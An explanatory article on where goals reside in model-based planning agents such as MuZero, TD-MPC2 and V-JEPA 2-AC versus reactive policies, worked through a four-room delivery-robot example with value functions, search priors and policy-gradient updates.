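# How goals are represented in model-based planning agents compared with reactive policies

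## What is a planning agent, and what is a reactive policy?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Thermostats, chess programs and self-driving taxis are all agents, but they differ in how they use that information to choose an action. A planning agent, or planner, predicts the outcome of each of several options, scores the predicted outcomes and takes the option with the best score. A reactive policy maps what the agent observes directly to an action, without comparing simulated outcomes.

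The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what an agent is trying to achieve. A planner has a component that scores outcomes, which an engineer may be able to find, read and change. A reactive policy can behave just as purposefully without such a component.

### Two robots and four rooms

Suppose a delivery robot enters a building, makes two turns and ends up in one of four rooms. A delivery is worth more in some rooms than in others.

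| First turn | Second turn | Room | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | up | A | 4 |
| left | down | B | 0 |
| right | up | C | 2 |
| right | down | D | 3 |

(The layout adapts a rat's maze from Niv, Joel and Dayan's *A normative perspective on motivation*, a paper on how animals choose actions.)

Suppose two robots make deliveries in the same building. The first, a planning agent, has a map of the corridors and a list of what each room is worth. At the entrance it simulates all four routes, scores them 4, 0, 2 and 3, and takes the best one, which is left and then up. The second robot has no map or list. It follows a reactive policy it learned in training, which is to go left at the entrance and up at the next junction. Both robots deliver to room A every time.

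Researchers usually describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2020), a survey, sets out the parts of such a process at the start. A state is a situation the agent can be in, such as being at the entrance, at the left junction or in room C. An action is a choice the agent can make in a state. A transition function gives the probability of each next state for the current state and action. In this building every turn works, so the probabilities are all 0 or 1. A reward function assigns a number to each step, here zero for the first turn and the room's worth for the second. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses such rewards to improve its behaviour.

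A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. Both robots have a policy, and the first robot's is whatever its simulations lead it to do. The word "policy" therefore applies whether or not an agent plans.

The agent is supposed to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

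The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the route to room A has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the route to room D has a return of 2.7. Since all four routes have the same length, discounting doesn't change their ranking. But if A were five turns away instead of two, its return would drop to about 2.62, and D would be the better destination.

A value function estimates the return still to come, either from a state or from taking a particular action in a state. For an action, the usual notation is Q(s, a), and it obeys a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

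Q(s, a) = expected [next reward + γ × Q(next state, next action)]

An algorithm can use this rule to work backwards from the rooms to the entrance. Turning left at the entrance earns no immediate reward, but it has a value of 4 (ignoring the discount from here on) because the robot gets 4 if it then goes up.

A value depends on the policy that the agent follows afterwards. If the robot tosses a coin at the second junction, turning left at the first junction is worth the average of 4 and 0, which is 2, and turning right is worth the average of 2 and 3, which is 2.5. Right is now the better first turn, even though the building and the rewards are the same. So a stored value, unlike a stored list of rewards, depends on assumptions about how the agent will act later.

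The last item is the world model, the part of an agent that predicts what follows from an action in a given state. Moerland and colleagues describe the most common type, a forward model, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. They add that a modeller can usually make it predict reward too by adding one output number. This is convenient, but it is useful to keep the two predictions separate when asking about goals. The first robot's map shows where a turn leads, while its list gives a score for ending up there. The list is the robot's evaluation function, meaning whatever supplies the scores a planner uses to compare predicted outcomes.

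### From the thermostat to the utility function

AIMA Exercises' *Intelligent Agents*, a problem set for a standard AI textbook, asks students to classify a thermostat that turns a furnace on when the room is at least 3 degrees below the setting and off when it is at least 3 degrees above. The natural answer is that it is a reflex agent, because it maps the current temperature directly to a switch position. The setting resembles a goal in that it is a stored target that affects behaviour, but the thermostat never predicts how warm the room would get with the furnace on, or how cold with it off. A planner with the same setting would make both predictions and compare them with the target, so it could start heating an hour before the tenants came home. An agent can therefore store a target without planning. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of an online AI textbook, describes the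 thermostat as having embedded preferences that it arguably does not know it has.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), the textbook the exercise draws on, sorts agents into four designs and illustrates all of them with an automated taxi, which was still hypothetical at the time.

Their simple reflex agent follows condition–action rules, such as braking when the car in front is braking. This rule needs only the current camera image.

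Some older cars, however, have confusing tail lights, and a single image will not show whether they are braking. Cars in the next lane are also out of view whenever the driver is not looking in the mirror. A second design, a reflex agent that keeps track of the world, addresses these problems. To update its picture of the unseen parts, it needs to encode how the world changes by itself and how its own actions affect it. This is effectively a world model, but having one does not make an agent a planner. This agent uses its model only to work out the current state of the world, and then applies a rule to choose an action.

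The goal-based agent uses the same knowledge to predict what each action would bring about, and combines these predictions with a stored description of desirable situations. At a road junction, a taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on, and information about the junction isn't enough to choose, because the right choice depends on where the passenger wants to go. Russell and Norvig point out that the designer of a reflex agent has done this reasoning in advance and put only the results in the rules. When it starts to rain, a goal-based taxi can update its knowledge of how well its brakes work, and all the relevant behaviour changes accordingly, whereas somebody has to rewrite a large number of the reflex taxi's rules. Similarly, a new destination requires changing one entry in the goal-based taxi but writing a new set of turning rules for the reflex taxi.

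Goals of this kind only divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Many routes reach the destination, but some are faster, safer or cheaper, so a utility-based agent gives each outcome a number, called its utility. Russell and Norvig say these numbers are needed in two situations. In the first, goals conflict, as speed and safety do. In the second, the agent has several goals but cannot be sure of achieving any of them, so it has to weigh each goal's likelihood of success against its importance. The first delivery robot is utility-based. If its designer had stored only the instruction "reach room A", the robot would have no reason to prefer D to B when A was shut.

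### Direct and amortised optimisation

A designer wrote the reflex taxi's rules. Today they would more likely come from training, and a distinction made by the researcher Beren Millidge fits that case better. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, Millidge separates two ways of getting a good answer out of a machine.

Direct optimisation searches for the best answer at the moment the agent needs it. Given the present state s, the agent computes

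a* = the action a with the highest score for s

and starts afresh at the next state. Amortised optimisation does the expensive work beforehand. A training process takes many situations together with good answers to them, and adjusts the parameters φ of a function f until f maps the one to the other reasonably well. After that the agent only has to evaluate

a = f(s; φ)

once for each decision. The name comes from statistics, where "amortised inference" spreads one large initial cost over a great many cheap uses.

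An amortised agent can use a trained function instead of a lookup table, which would be too big for any large problem. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for playing chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. A trained function needs far fewer numbers because it generalises from its training cases to similar ones. In Millidge's chess example, a searching program needs the rules and a great deal of computing power, whereas an amortised player would have to learn from millions of games. If the searcher has more computing power when it chooses a move, it can look further ahead and may find a move unlike any it has made before. The amortised player's behaviour in new positions depends on how well its function generalises beyond the training data.

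Reinforcement learning algorithms have no dataset of correct answers to train on, so they use substitutes, such as value estimates that they correct step by step, or updates that make an action more likely when high returns followed it. In either case, the reward affects the agent's behavior by changing φ during training. The trained agent acts by evaluating f, which doesn't require the reward function.

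Most real systems mix the two. A learned policy suggests promising actions, so the search doesn't waste time on hopeless ones, and a learned value function estimates how good a position is where the search stops. Millidge gives the game-playing programs AlphaGo and EfficientZero as examples, and thinks people are hybrids too, close to fully amortised on familiar tasks or when distracted, but able to plan when a problem is new and they have the energy. A hybrid version of the delivery robot could simulate only the first turn, then look up the value of each junction in a learned table, 4 for the left and 3 for the right. This robot is a planner because it compares predicted outcomes, but it stores nothing about rooms, and the scores it compares come from earlier training.

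Millidge treats direct optimisation as closely related to "model-based" reinforcement learning, and amortised optimisation to "model-free". These pairings are only approximate. Moerland and colleagues count a method as model-based if it uses a model of the task and also learns a general policy or value function. Their examples include Dyna, a design from 1991 that learns a world model and uses simulated steps as extra practice for its value estimates. When the basic version of Dyna acts, it picks the action with the highest stored value, without simulating. A program that searches from the written rules of a game and learns nothing falls outside their definition, though it plans at every move. An agent is a planner if it does decision-time planning, which means simulating and scoring options when it has to choose.

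### Three meanings of "goal"

People who disagree about whether a machine has goals often mean different things by "goal". The word can refer to a representation the agent consults, a pattern in its behaviour, or the objective its training optimised.

When Russell and Norvig give the taxi a destination, they are treating a goal as a representation. Abel and Ho (2026) develop this idea from cognitive science in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, where they describe two key properties of goals. First, goals control rational behaviour. For example, someone with the goal of running the Boston marathon trains, eats well and turns up at the starting line. A desire may have no effect on what a person does, and a habit may persist when it no longer makes sense, so neither is a goal in this sense. Second, goals combine with one another and with knowledge about the world. A runner who wants to avoid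 injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch, although the goal has not changed. Abel and Ho suggest that combining with knowledge may be the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour, but they say the two properties are not a strict definition.

They also give an example that applies to stored behaviour. A rat wants a large cheese and a small blue one, and its best path bends to one side to collect both. On another occasion it wants the large cheese and a small pink one, and the path bends differently. If the rat has both goals at once, averaging the two paths could send it straight to the large cheese, past both of the small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a path. An agent that has kept only the paths can't do this because it no longer has the goals to combine.

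On the second meaning, an agent has a goal if we can predict what it does by attributing one to it, regardless of its inner workings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, for example, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a forum post, discusses two noughts-and-crosses players devised by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. One searches through the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks its move up in a giant table. They play identically, so on this meaning either both have the goal of winning or neither does.

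*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness only indicates how well some formal model fits the system, and is not an objective measure. That seems right for goals as patterns in behaviour, since several models may fit the same actions. It is less convincing for goals as representations, because whether the first delivery robot contains a list of worths, and whether its route depends on that list, are questions about the robot itself. The paper argues that probing a system's insides also requires a theory of what its internal states mean. This is a serious problem for a neural network, though hardly one for a typed list.

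The third meaning is the usual one in reinforcement learning, where the reward function represents the agent's goal. Abel and Ho warn against reading too much into the numbers. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own and only helps rank policies from better to worse. If the four rooms were worth 14, 10, 12 and 13 instead of 4, 0, 2 and 3, every route would keep its rank and the robot would have the same goal. An objective in this sense also doesn't have to exist inside the agent. Russell and Norvig note in a footnote that goals may simply describe the measure by which people will judge the design. Their example is the square-root key on a calculator, which performs well without any explicit knowledge of that measure. When training does produce an internal objective, it may be the wrong one. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, argues that sufficiently capable models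 can acquire goals that diverge from those their developers specified.

Whether each of the two delivery robots has a goal depends on what "goal" means. If a goal is a representation, only the first robot has one. If it is a pattern in behaviour, both do, though "reach the most valuable room", "reach room A" and "turn left, then up" fit their behaviour equally well. If it is the objective of training, the first robot may not have one, because an engineer could have typed in its map and list by hand. In that case, only the second robot has a goal, even though it stores nothing about rooms or their value.

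## Where is the goal in an agent that plans?

The first delivery robot keeps its goal in a typed list that anyone can read. Few of the planners that researchers have built in the past decade have such a list. Most of them learn their scores from experience, and many learn the scores, the world model and a policy together from the same rewards. Following a single decision from start to finish is a good way to find out which parts of these planners represent the goal.

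### One decision, step by step

Engineers call the usual procedure model predictive control. The agent proposes action sequences, each a few steps long. Its world model predicts the states that each sequence would lead to, and its evaluation function scores those predictions. The agent then carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and starts again. Replanning after every action limits the damage from bad predictions, because by the time the agent reaches the fourth step of its original plan, it has replaced that plan three times.

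Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, give a typical scoring formula. TD-MPC2 is a planner that controls simulated robot bodies, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, counts it among the strongest model-based agents of the mid-2020s for such tasks. For a sequence of n actions, the formula is essentially

score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV

Each r is the reward the agent's reward model predicts for one step, and V is the value function's estimate of all the reward after the last simulated step. The number of simulated steps, n, is the planning horizon.

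With γ = 0.9 and a horizon of two, the delivery robot simulates each route to its end. Nothing follows a delivery, so V is zero and the whole score comes from the list of rooms. Room A scores 3.6 and room D scores 2.7, matching the returns worked out earlier, so the robot turns left. With a horizon of one, the simulation stops at the junction. The first turn earns nothing, so the list contributes nothing, and the score comes entirely from the value function's stored values for the two junctions, 4 and 3, which the hybrid version also used. Discounted by one step, these give 3.6 and 2.7 again. The robot makes the same choice, but without the value function both turns would score zero.

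A robot arm or leg can move in infinitely many ways at each step, so TD-MPC2 cannot check every option. It draws action sequences at random from a bell curve, scores them, shifts the curve towards those that scored well, and repeats this a fixed number of times. A learned policy contributes some of the sequences to speed up the search. The simulation takes place in a latent space. An encoder compresses each observation into a set of numbers, and the world model predicts how those numbers will change, without producing a picture of the future.

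### A photograph as the goal

V-JEPA 2-AC, a Meta system that controls a robot arm, has an evaluation function that is almost as easy to change as a typed list. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), its developers trained an encoder on a large collection of videos, then froze it. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. The predictor learned how each movement changes the encoded picture. In this stage, they used no rewards and no information about the arm's task or whether it succeeded.

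The goal arrives only after training, as a photograph of the desired result. The planner encodes the photograph, predicts the encoded picture that would follow from each candidate movement, and computes

distance = sum of |predicted − goal| over all the numbers in the encoding

It chooses the movement with the smallest distance, looks at the scene again and replans. It has no reward model and no value function.

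The developers tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a reactive policy they had trained to imitate recorded movements, which takes the goal photograph as an extra input. The success rates below are averages over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
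| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

With so few trials, the small differences mean little, but the advantage with cups is hard to attribute to chance. In one of the laboratories, the developers also tested a planner built on Cosmos, a video-generation model, and again scored predictions by their distance from the encoded goal. It reached the goal position in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed either object. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Cosmos was so slow that the planner could evaluate only a tenth as many candidates per round, and it still took four minutes per action, compared with 16 seconds for the other planner. But the result illustrates that a planner with a good goal can fail if its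 world model isn't good enough.

The people who supplied the goal photographs also did some of the planning. For picking and placing, they supplied three, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner worked towards these for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. In the comparison with Cosmos, it simulated only one action at a time, so it could choose only movements that immediately brought the picture closer to the goal. The developers acknowledge that doing the task without the intermediate photographs would require planning further ahead.

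Distance is also a crude way to express what somebody wants. The encoding of one picture consists of 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, about 360,000 in all, and the formula gives them equal weight. A photograph of a cup on a shelf also records where the arm was and what else was in view, and the planner will try to reproduce those things too. According to *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), every model of this family in use so far relies on a distance that somebody wrote by hand after training. The paper proposes a learned score instead, based on how likely the goal is to follow from the candidate actions. (The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued for giving agents a separate cost module, and the hand-written distance is a simple example.)

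Changing the formula cannot help if the encoder has discarded the relevant information. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes one version of this problem, "physical representation laziness", in which the encoder produces varied and apparently healthy encodings but omits physical quantities needed for planning. Extra training on those quantities improved both the predictions and the planner's success rate. The encoder therefore limits which goals a user can express, even though the goal is a separate input here.

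### Scores learned from reward

Game-playing programs usually have no picture of the desired result. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from a single kind of reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and its successor AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero's neural network, which outputs a probability for every possible move in a position and an estimate of how likely the current player is to win. The second output is a value function, which supplies the scores used in planning.

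The program looks ahead by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations over many simulations. In each simulation it starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value estimate of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. P, called the prior, is the probability that the network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. U therefore starts higher for moves with a higher prior and shrinks as the search tries them more often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there. After the simulations, the program chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one.

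Silver and colleagues also entered the network in a tournament without the search, letting it play whichever move had the highest probability. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program with five seconds per move. The search therefore added 2,130 points, on a scale where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning three games out of four. But the network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion two years earlier (3,144). It had learned a good deal about how to win and could use that knowledge without comparing any outcomes. Researchers have since studied whether a network like this does some looking ahead internally, using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative.

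AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to simulate moves. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) removed that requirement in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Their program, MuZero, learns three functions together. The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a set of numbers inside the network. The second predicts the next hidden state and a reward from a hidden state and an action. The third predicts a policy and a value from a hidden state. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a record on a collection of 57 Atari games.

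As in TD-MPC2, the score that MuZero sends back up its search tree is the sum of predicted rewards along the simulated path plus a discounted value at the end. Atari games give points during play, so the predicted rewards contribute to the score. Board games give no reward until the last move and use no discount, so before that point the score comes entirely from the value function. When AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it takes the result from the rules. MuZero uses its own value estimate even there, so every reward and value in its search comes from a trained network. These learned parts may conflict with each other or with the true reward, which raises the separate question of which of them the agent pursues.

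Dreamer, another family of agents, also has a learned reward model and value function, but uses them at a different time, during training. In *Dream to Fly* (2025), which applies the third version to drones, an actor chooses actions inside the learned world model for 16 imagined steps. The reward model supplies a reward for each step, and the value function, called the critic, estimates the rewards that would follow the last one. Training then adjusts the actor to increase its imagined returns. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), on the second version, reports running 2,500 imagined sequences in parallel on a single graphics processor. The reward model, the critic and the actor are separate parts in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the main paper on the third version.

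When a trained Dreamer acts, it doesn't compare any of this; the actor just produces an action. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes every version up to the fourth as background planning, though it notes that Dreamer's predecessor, PlaNet, did plan when choosing an action. When Dreamer chooses, it resembles Russell and Norvig's reflex taxi that keeps track of the world, since the actor works on states that the world model has inferred from what the agent has seen. Like Dyna, Dreamer has an evaluation function but is not a planner in the sense used here. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (Alver and Precup, 2022) adds that a decision-time planner, unlike a background planner, never alters its stored value estimates through its simulations.

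### The policy, the horizon and the discount

The policy that proposes candidates can have a large effect on what a planner does, because the planner cannot choose an option that the search never tries, however high its score would have been. To calculate the effect from the selection rule, suppose a position has two legal moves, X and Y. Scores run from 0 to 1, an untried move starts at 0, and X keeps an average of 0.5 however often the search tries it. Under MuZero's version of the rule, which specifies U exactly, the search first tries Y after about 30 simulations if Y's prior is 0.1, and after about 1,600 if it is 0.01. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games, so with the lower prior it would choose X without trying Y.

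This is deliberate, and it is why these programs can plan at all in games with so many continuations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined 70 million. But the policy learned which moves to propose under the old goal, because training pushed its probabilities towards the moves chosen by a search for wins.

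In some tasks, search adds little to the policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following the policy alone. More simulations helped slightly, up to about 100. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches a hundred times longer than those used in training. So the same design can depend heavily on its evaluation function in one game and only a little in another.

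The horizon determines how much of a plan's score comes from the reward model and how much from the value function. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, with a discount factor of 0.99, its total return is 100. When the planner simulates five steps, the reward model accounts for 4.9 of this and the value function for the other 95.1, so an engineer who replaced only the reward model would change about a twentieth of the score. With a longer horizon, the reward model would account for more of the score, but the planner would also depend on predictions further into the future, which are usually worse. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), on the first version of TD-MPC, describes starting training with a horizon of one step and lengthening it gradually, because the model's errors would otherwise dominate the planning early on.

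Discounting affects an agent's goal. MuZero's discount for Atari is 0.997 per decision, so a reward loses half its weight after about 230 decisions, or around 15 seconds of play. Two agents with the same reward model but different discounts can have different goals, and a designer who inspected only the reward model would miss the difference. The delivery robot's goal depended on the discount in this way when room A was five turns away.

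### World models that leave out what does not affect value

Much of the appeal of keeping a world model separate from an evaluation function is that the agent can reuse the model for a different goal, as a robot can use the same map of a building to visit a different list of rooms. This assumes that the model, like a map, describes the environment whatever the goal is. MuZero's model may not. Its hidden state does not have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. It only has to support good predictions of rewards, values and policies.

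The theory behind this is value equivalence. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define it for a chosen set of policies. Let vᵖ(s) be the return that policy p would really earn from state s, and let mᵖ(s) be the return it would earn if the model were the world. The model is properly value equivalent if

mᵖ(s) = vᵖ(s) for every state s and every policy p in the set

A model can satisfy this condition while being wrong about everything that doesn't affect the return, such as the background of an image. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the condition holds for all deterministic policies, planning with the model produces a policy that is optimal in the real environment. The model can therefore omit irrelevant details without making the agent's policy worse, and omitting them makes the model easier to learn.

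But all the returns in the definition come from one reward function. Suppose only room D has a window. Windows do not affect what a delivery is worth, so a value-equivalent model of the building can omit them. If C and D were both worth 3, the model could even treat them as the same room. If the owner later wanted parcels delivered to the room with the window, the model would lack the information needed to apply the new score, because the old goal determined which differences between outcomes the agent can represent.

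In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that a purposeful agent's description of the world and its preferences both develop out of its goal, so it is a mistake to treat the description as neutral and the preferences as an addition. For example, a person crossing a busy road needs to represent the crossing and the signal, while a person hailing a taxi needs to represent which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. This is about right for MuZero, but it seems too strong as a general claim about artificial agents, since V-JEPA 2-AC's developers trained its encoder and predictor before anyone had given it a goal.

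The proof about optimal planning also assumes a model that is right about all deterministic policies, while MuZero learns from the games that its own policy plays. Grimm and colleagues show that, under some mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error limits the model's errors about that policy. Even this may be optimistic, because *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that minimizing the usual training losses, including MuZero's, does not in general minimize the error in the value function. It adds that training a model only on value does nothing to keep it accurate once the policy changes.

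In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. For many sequences of actions, they compared the return that an agent's model predicted with the return that the sequence earned. Predictions a step or two ahead were very accurate for the agent's usual behaviour. Errors grew as predictions extended further ahead, and were larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, a model from early in training gave badly wrong predictions for the better policies that the same agent learned later.

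Next, He and colleagues tested whether the model could support a search without help from the other learned parts. They replaced the value network with random continuations inside the model and gave every action the same prior. This search worked somewhat on the pole task, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics, and it failed completely on the other two tasks. When they restored the learned prior, planning did better than the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. They explain the prior's effect by its link to the training data, since the model has learned most about the actions that the policy favours. On the pole task, they confirmed that searches with the learned prior had smaller prediction errors.

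These are small tasks, and MuZero's model seems to be better in board games. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues trained versions of MuZero with an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures. The predicted states stayed closer to the real ones in Go and Gomoku, a game where players try to get five stones in a row, than in three Atari games. When the search tree contained impossible positions, such as moves after the end of a game, the pictures became blurred, but the value estimates were often still sensible. Averaging over many simulations also cancelled some of the errors, although past a certain depth more simulations could make play worse. These results don't show how the model would handle a new goal, because all the play examined was aimed at the original one.

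### Changing the scores and nothing else

Suppose the delivery robot now collects rubbish, and its owner wants the rubbish left in the least valuable room. An engineer reverses the sign of every entry in the list, so that A is worth −4, B 0, C −2 and D −3. With a horizon of two, the robot simulates all four routes and goes left and down to B, as it should. With a horizon of one, it also needs new values for the junctions, so the engineer reverses those too, giving −4 for the left and −3 for the right. The robot turns right, compares C with D, and leaves the rubbish in C.

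The mistake came from the stored 4 for the left junction, since the map and the new list were both correct. That 4 was the value of going left *and then on to room A*. A robot looking for the lowest-valued room would go on to B instead, so the correct new values are 0 and −2. Reversing a learned value function does not reverse the goal, because the learned values still depend on the old policy. The engineer has to recompute the values or have the robot plan far enough ahead not to need them.

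V-JEPA 2-AC avoids this problem because it has no value function, and it is the easiest of the systems described here to redirect. A user can set a new goal by supplying a new photograph, without retraining the system. The goals a user can set still depend on the encoder, and on whether someone can supply intermediate pictures for tasks that the planner cannot complete by moving steadily closer to the goal.

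To change TD-MPC2's goal, an engineer would have to replace at least the reward model and the value function, and the policy would still propose actions based on its old training. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) removed all three parts from trained agents and planned with the world model alone. Agents trained on exact physical measurements, such as the angle and speed of a pole, performed as well as before. Agents trained on images did much worse on two of the three tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. On the pole task, the image-trained model's predictions ten steps ahead accounted for about 30% of the variation in the encoded states, against 97% for the model trained on measurements. The parts trained on reward had been compensating for a poor world model, so the agents had scored well despite it.

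The tasks in that experiment stayed the same, so a new goal could only be harder. The version of TD-MPC2 that performs 80 tasks adds a further difficulty, because a set of numbers identifying the task feeds into its encoder, world model, reward model, value function and policy. When Hansen and colleagues gave a 70-task version ten new tasks, they retrained the whole agent and did not try changing only the scores. The retrained agent did about twice as well as one trained from scratch with the same small amount of practice, which suggests that much of what it had learned carried over.

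For MuZero, I would expect a new evaluation function to work poorly unless the new goal is close to the old one.

If the search keeps the old policy, it will mostly try actions that suited the old goal. Without that policy, it will reach situations where evidence from He and colleagues suggests the model's predictions are unreliable. The hidden states may also lack the information needed for the new scores. Retraining the three functions together would solve these problems, but that amounts to training a new agent.

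AlphaZero has an advantage because its simulations follow the real rules of the game, so they stay accurate whatever the program is trying to do. Suppose an engineer reverses all its scores so that it tries to lose. Near the end of a game, the search can reach final positions, where the reversed results are exactly right. Earlier in the game, it has to use the value network, whose estimates are based on both sides playing to win, so it makes the same mistake as the delivery robot on a larger scale. The old policy also gives terrible moves very low priors, which delays the search in trying them, although the delay shrinks once the favoured moves start to score badly. In the example with two moves, if X's average falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the search first tries a move with a prior of 0.01 after about 420 simulations instead of 1,600. That is within the 800 available, so the search would still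 respond to the new scores, but slowly.

Replacing the reward model and critic of a trained Dreamer would not change its actions until training resumed, because the actor does not use them to choose actions. Retraining could be fairly easy, however, because the actor can train on the new task inside the existing world model. That model also learns to reconstruct the agent's observations, so it is less likely than MuZero's to have left out information the new goal requires.

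## Where is the goal in a reactive policy?

The second delivery robot has no list of rooms for an engineer to edit. It turns left and then up because deliveries to room A earned high rewards in training. Tracing how a single reward changes the policy helps show what remains of the goal in a robot like this.

### How a reward changes a policy

Suppose the robot stores two numbers for the entrance, one for each turn. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (2018), calls such numbers preferences. A formula known as softmax converts them into probabilities:

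probability of left = e^(left preference) / [e^(left preference) + e^(right preference)]

Both preferences start at zero, so each turn has a probability of 0.5. After each delivery the robot applies an update rule. The simplest rule of the policy-gradient family is REINFORCE:

θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, π(a | s, θ) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, G for the return that followed, and α for the step size. The last factor, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely in state s, and the rule moves θ further in that direction when the return is larger. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by the action's probability. Without this correction, an action that the policy already favoured would be updated more often than the others, and could become the most likely action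 without producing higher returns.

With softmax preferences, the direction is simple to work out. It is 1 minus the probability for the action taken, and minus the probability for every other action. Suppose the robot goes left and up and delivers to room A, so that G is 4 (again ignoring the discount), with a step size of 0.1:

left preference = 0 + 0.1 × 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

right preference = 0 − 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = −0.2

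The probability of turning left rises from 0.5 to about 0.6, and the probability of going up at the junction rises by a similar amount. The robot no longer needs the reward of 4 and can discard it, keeping only these two changes.

The update doesn't need a map either. The probability of a whole route is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the building's transition probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The building's terms don't contain θ, so their gradient is zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the agent can improve its policy while treating the world as an unknown source of samples.

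Early in training, the average update favours the wrong first turn. While the robot still chooses either turn with equal probability at the second junction, going right first earns an average reward of 2.5, compared with 2 for going left. Averaged over the four routes, the first update lowers the preference for left by 0.0125. Left becomes the better first turn only after the robot has learned to go up often enough at the left junction. If it has acquired a strong habit of going right by then, it will rarely visit the left junction and may settle on room D. The general reason, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), is that the gradient is only a local direction and does not guarantee the best policy. Two robots trained with the same reward list can therefore end up with different habits.

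Many versions of the rule subtract a baseline from G, often an estimate of the return the agent usually gets. If the robot subtracts 2.25, the average of the four rooms, a delivery to A counts as +1.75. A delivery to C, which is worth 2, counts as −0.25 and makes the turns that led to it less likely. The baseline doesn't change the average update, but it makes individual updates vary less. Adding 10 to every room's reward wouldn't change the robot's goal, but without a baseline, a delivery to B would then strengthen the left turn two and a half times as much as the delivery to A did above. With a baseline of 12.25, every update would be the same as with the original rewards and a baseline of 2.25.

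After long training, the left preference is far above the right one, but the size of the gap doesn't measure anything about the rooms. Sutton and Barto note that preferences do not approach particular values. If one action is best, training keeps pushing its preference further above the rest. The final policy would go left almost every time whether room A was worth 4 or 400. An engineer with only the policy couldn't work out what the rooms were worth, or whether D would be an acceptable substitute for A. A large neural network can store more than action tendencies, and some trained networks do appear to look ahead, but the update rule doesn't require them to store a score for outcomes.

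### Brooks's argument

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that most competent behaviour should work this way. He was reacting against robots like Shakey, which researchers at SRI in California built around 1970. Shakey turned camera images into a symbolic description of its surroundings, and a planning program then worked out the steps to a goal that somebody had typed in. Shakey performed well in bare, carefully lit rooms containing large painted blocks, but Brooks doubted that any vision system would produce such a complete description of an ordinary office. He thought a robot that keeps looking doesn't need one, because it can use the world as its own model.

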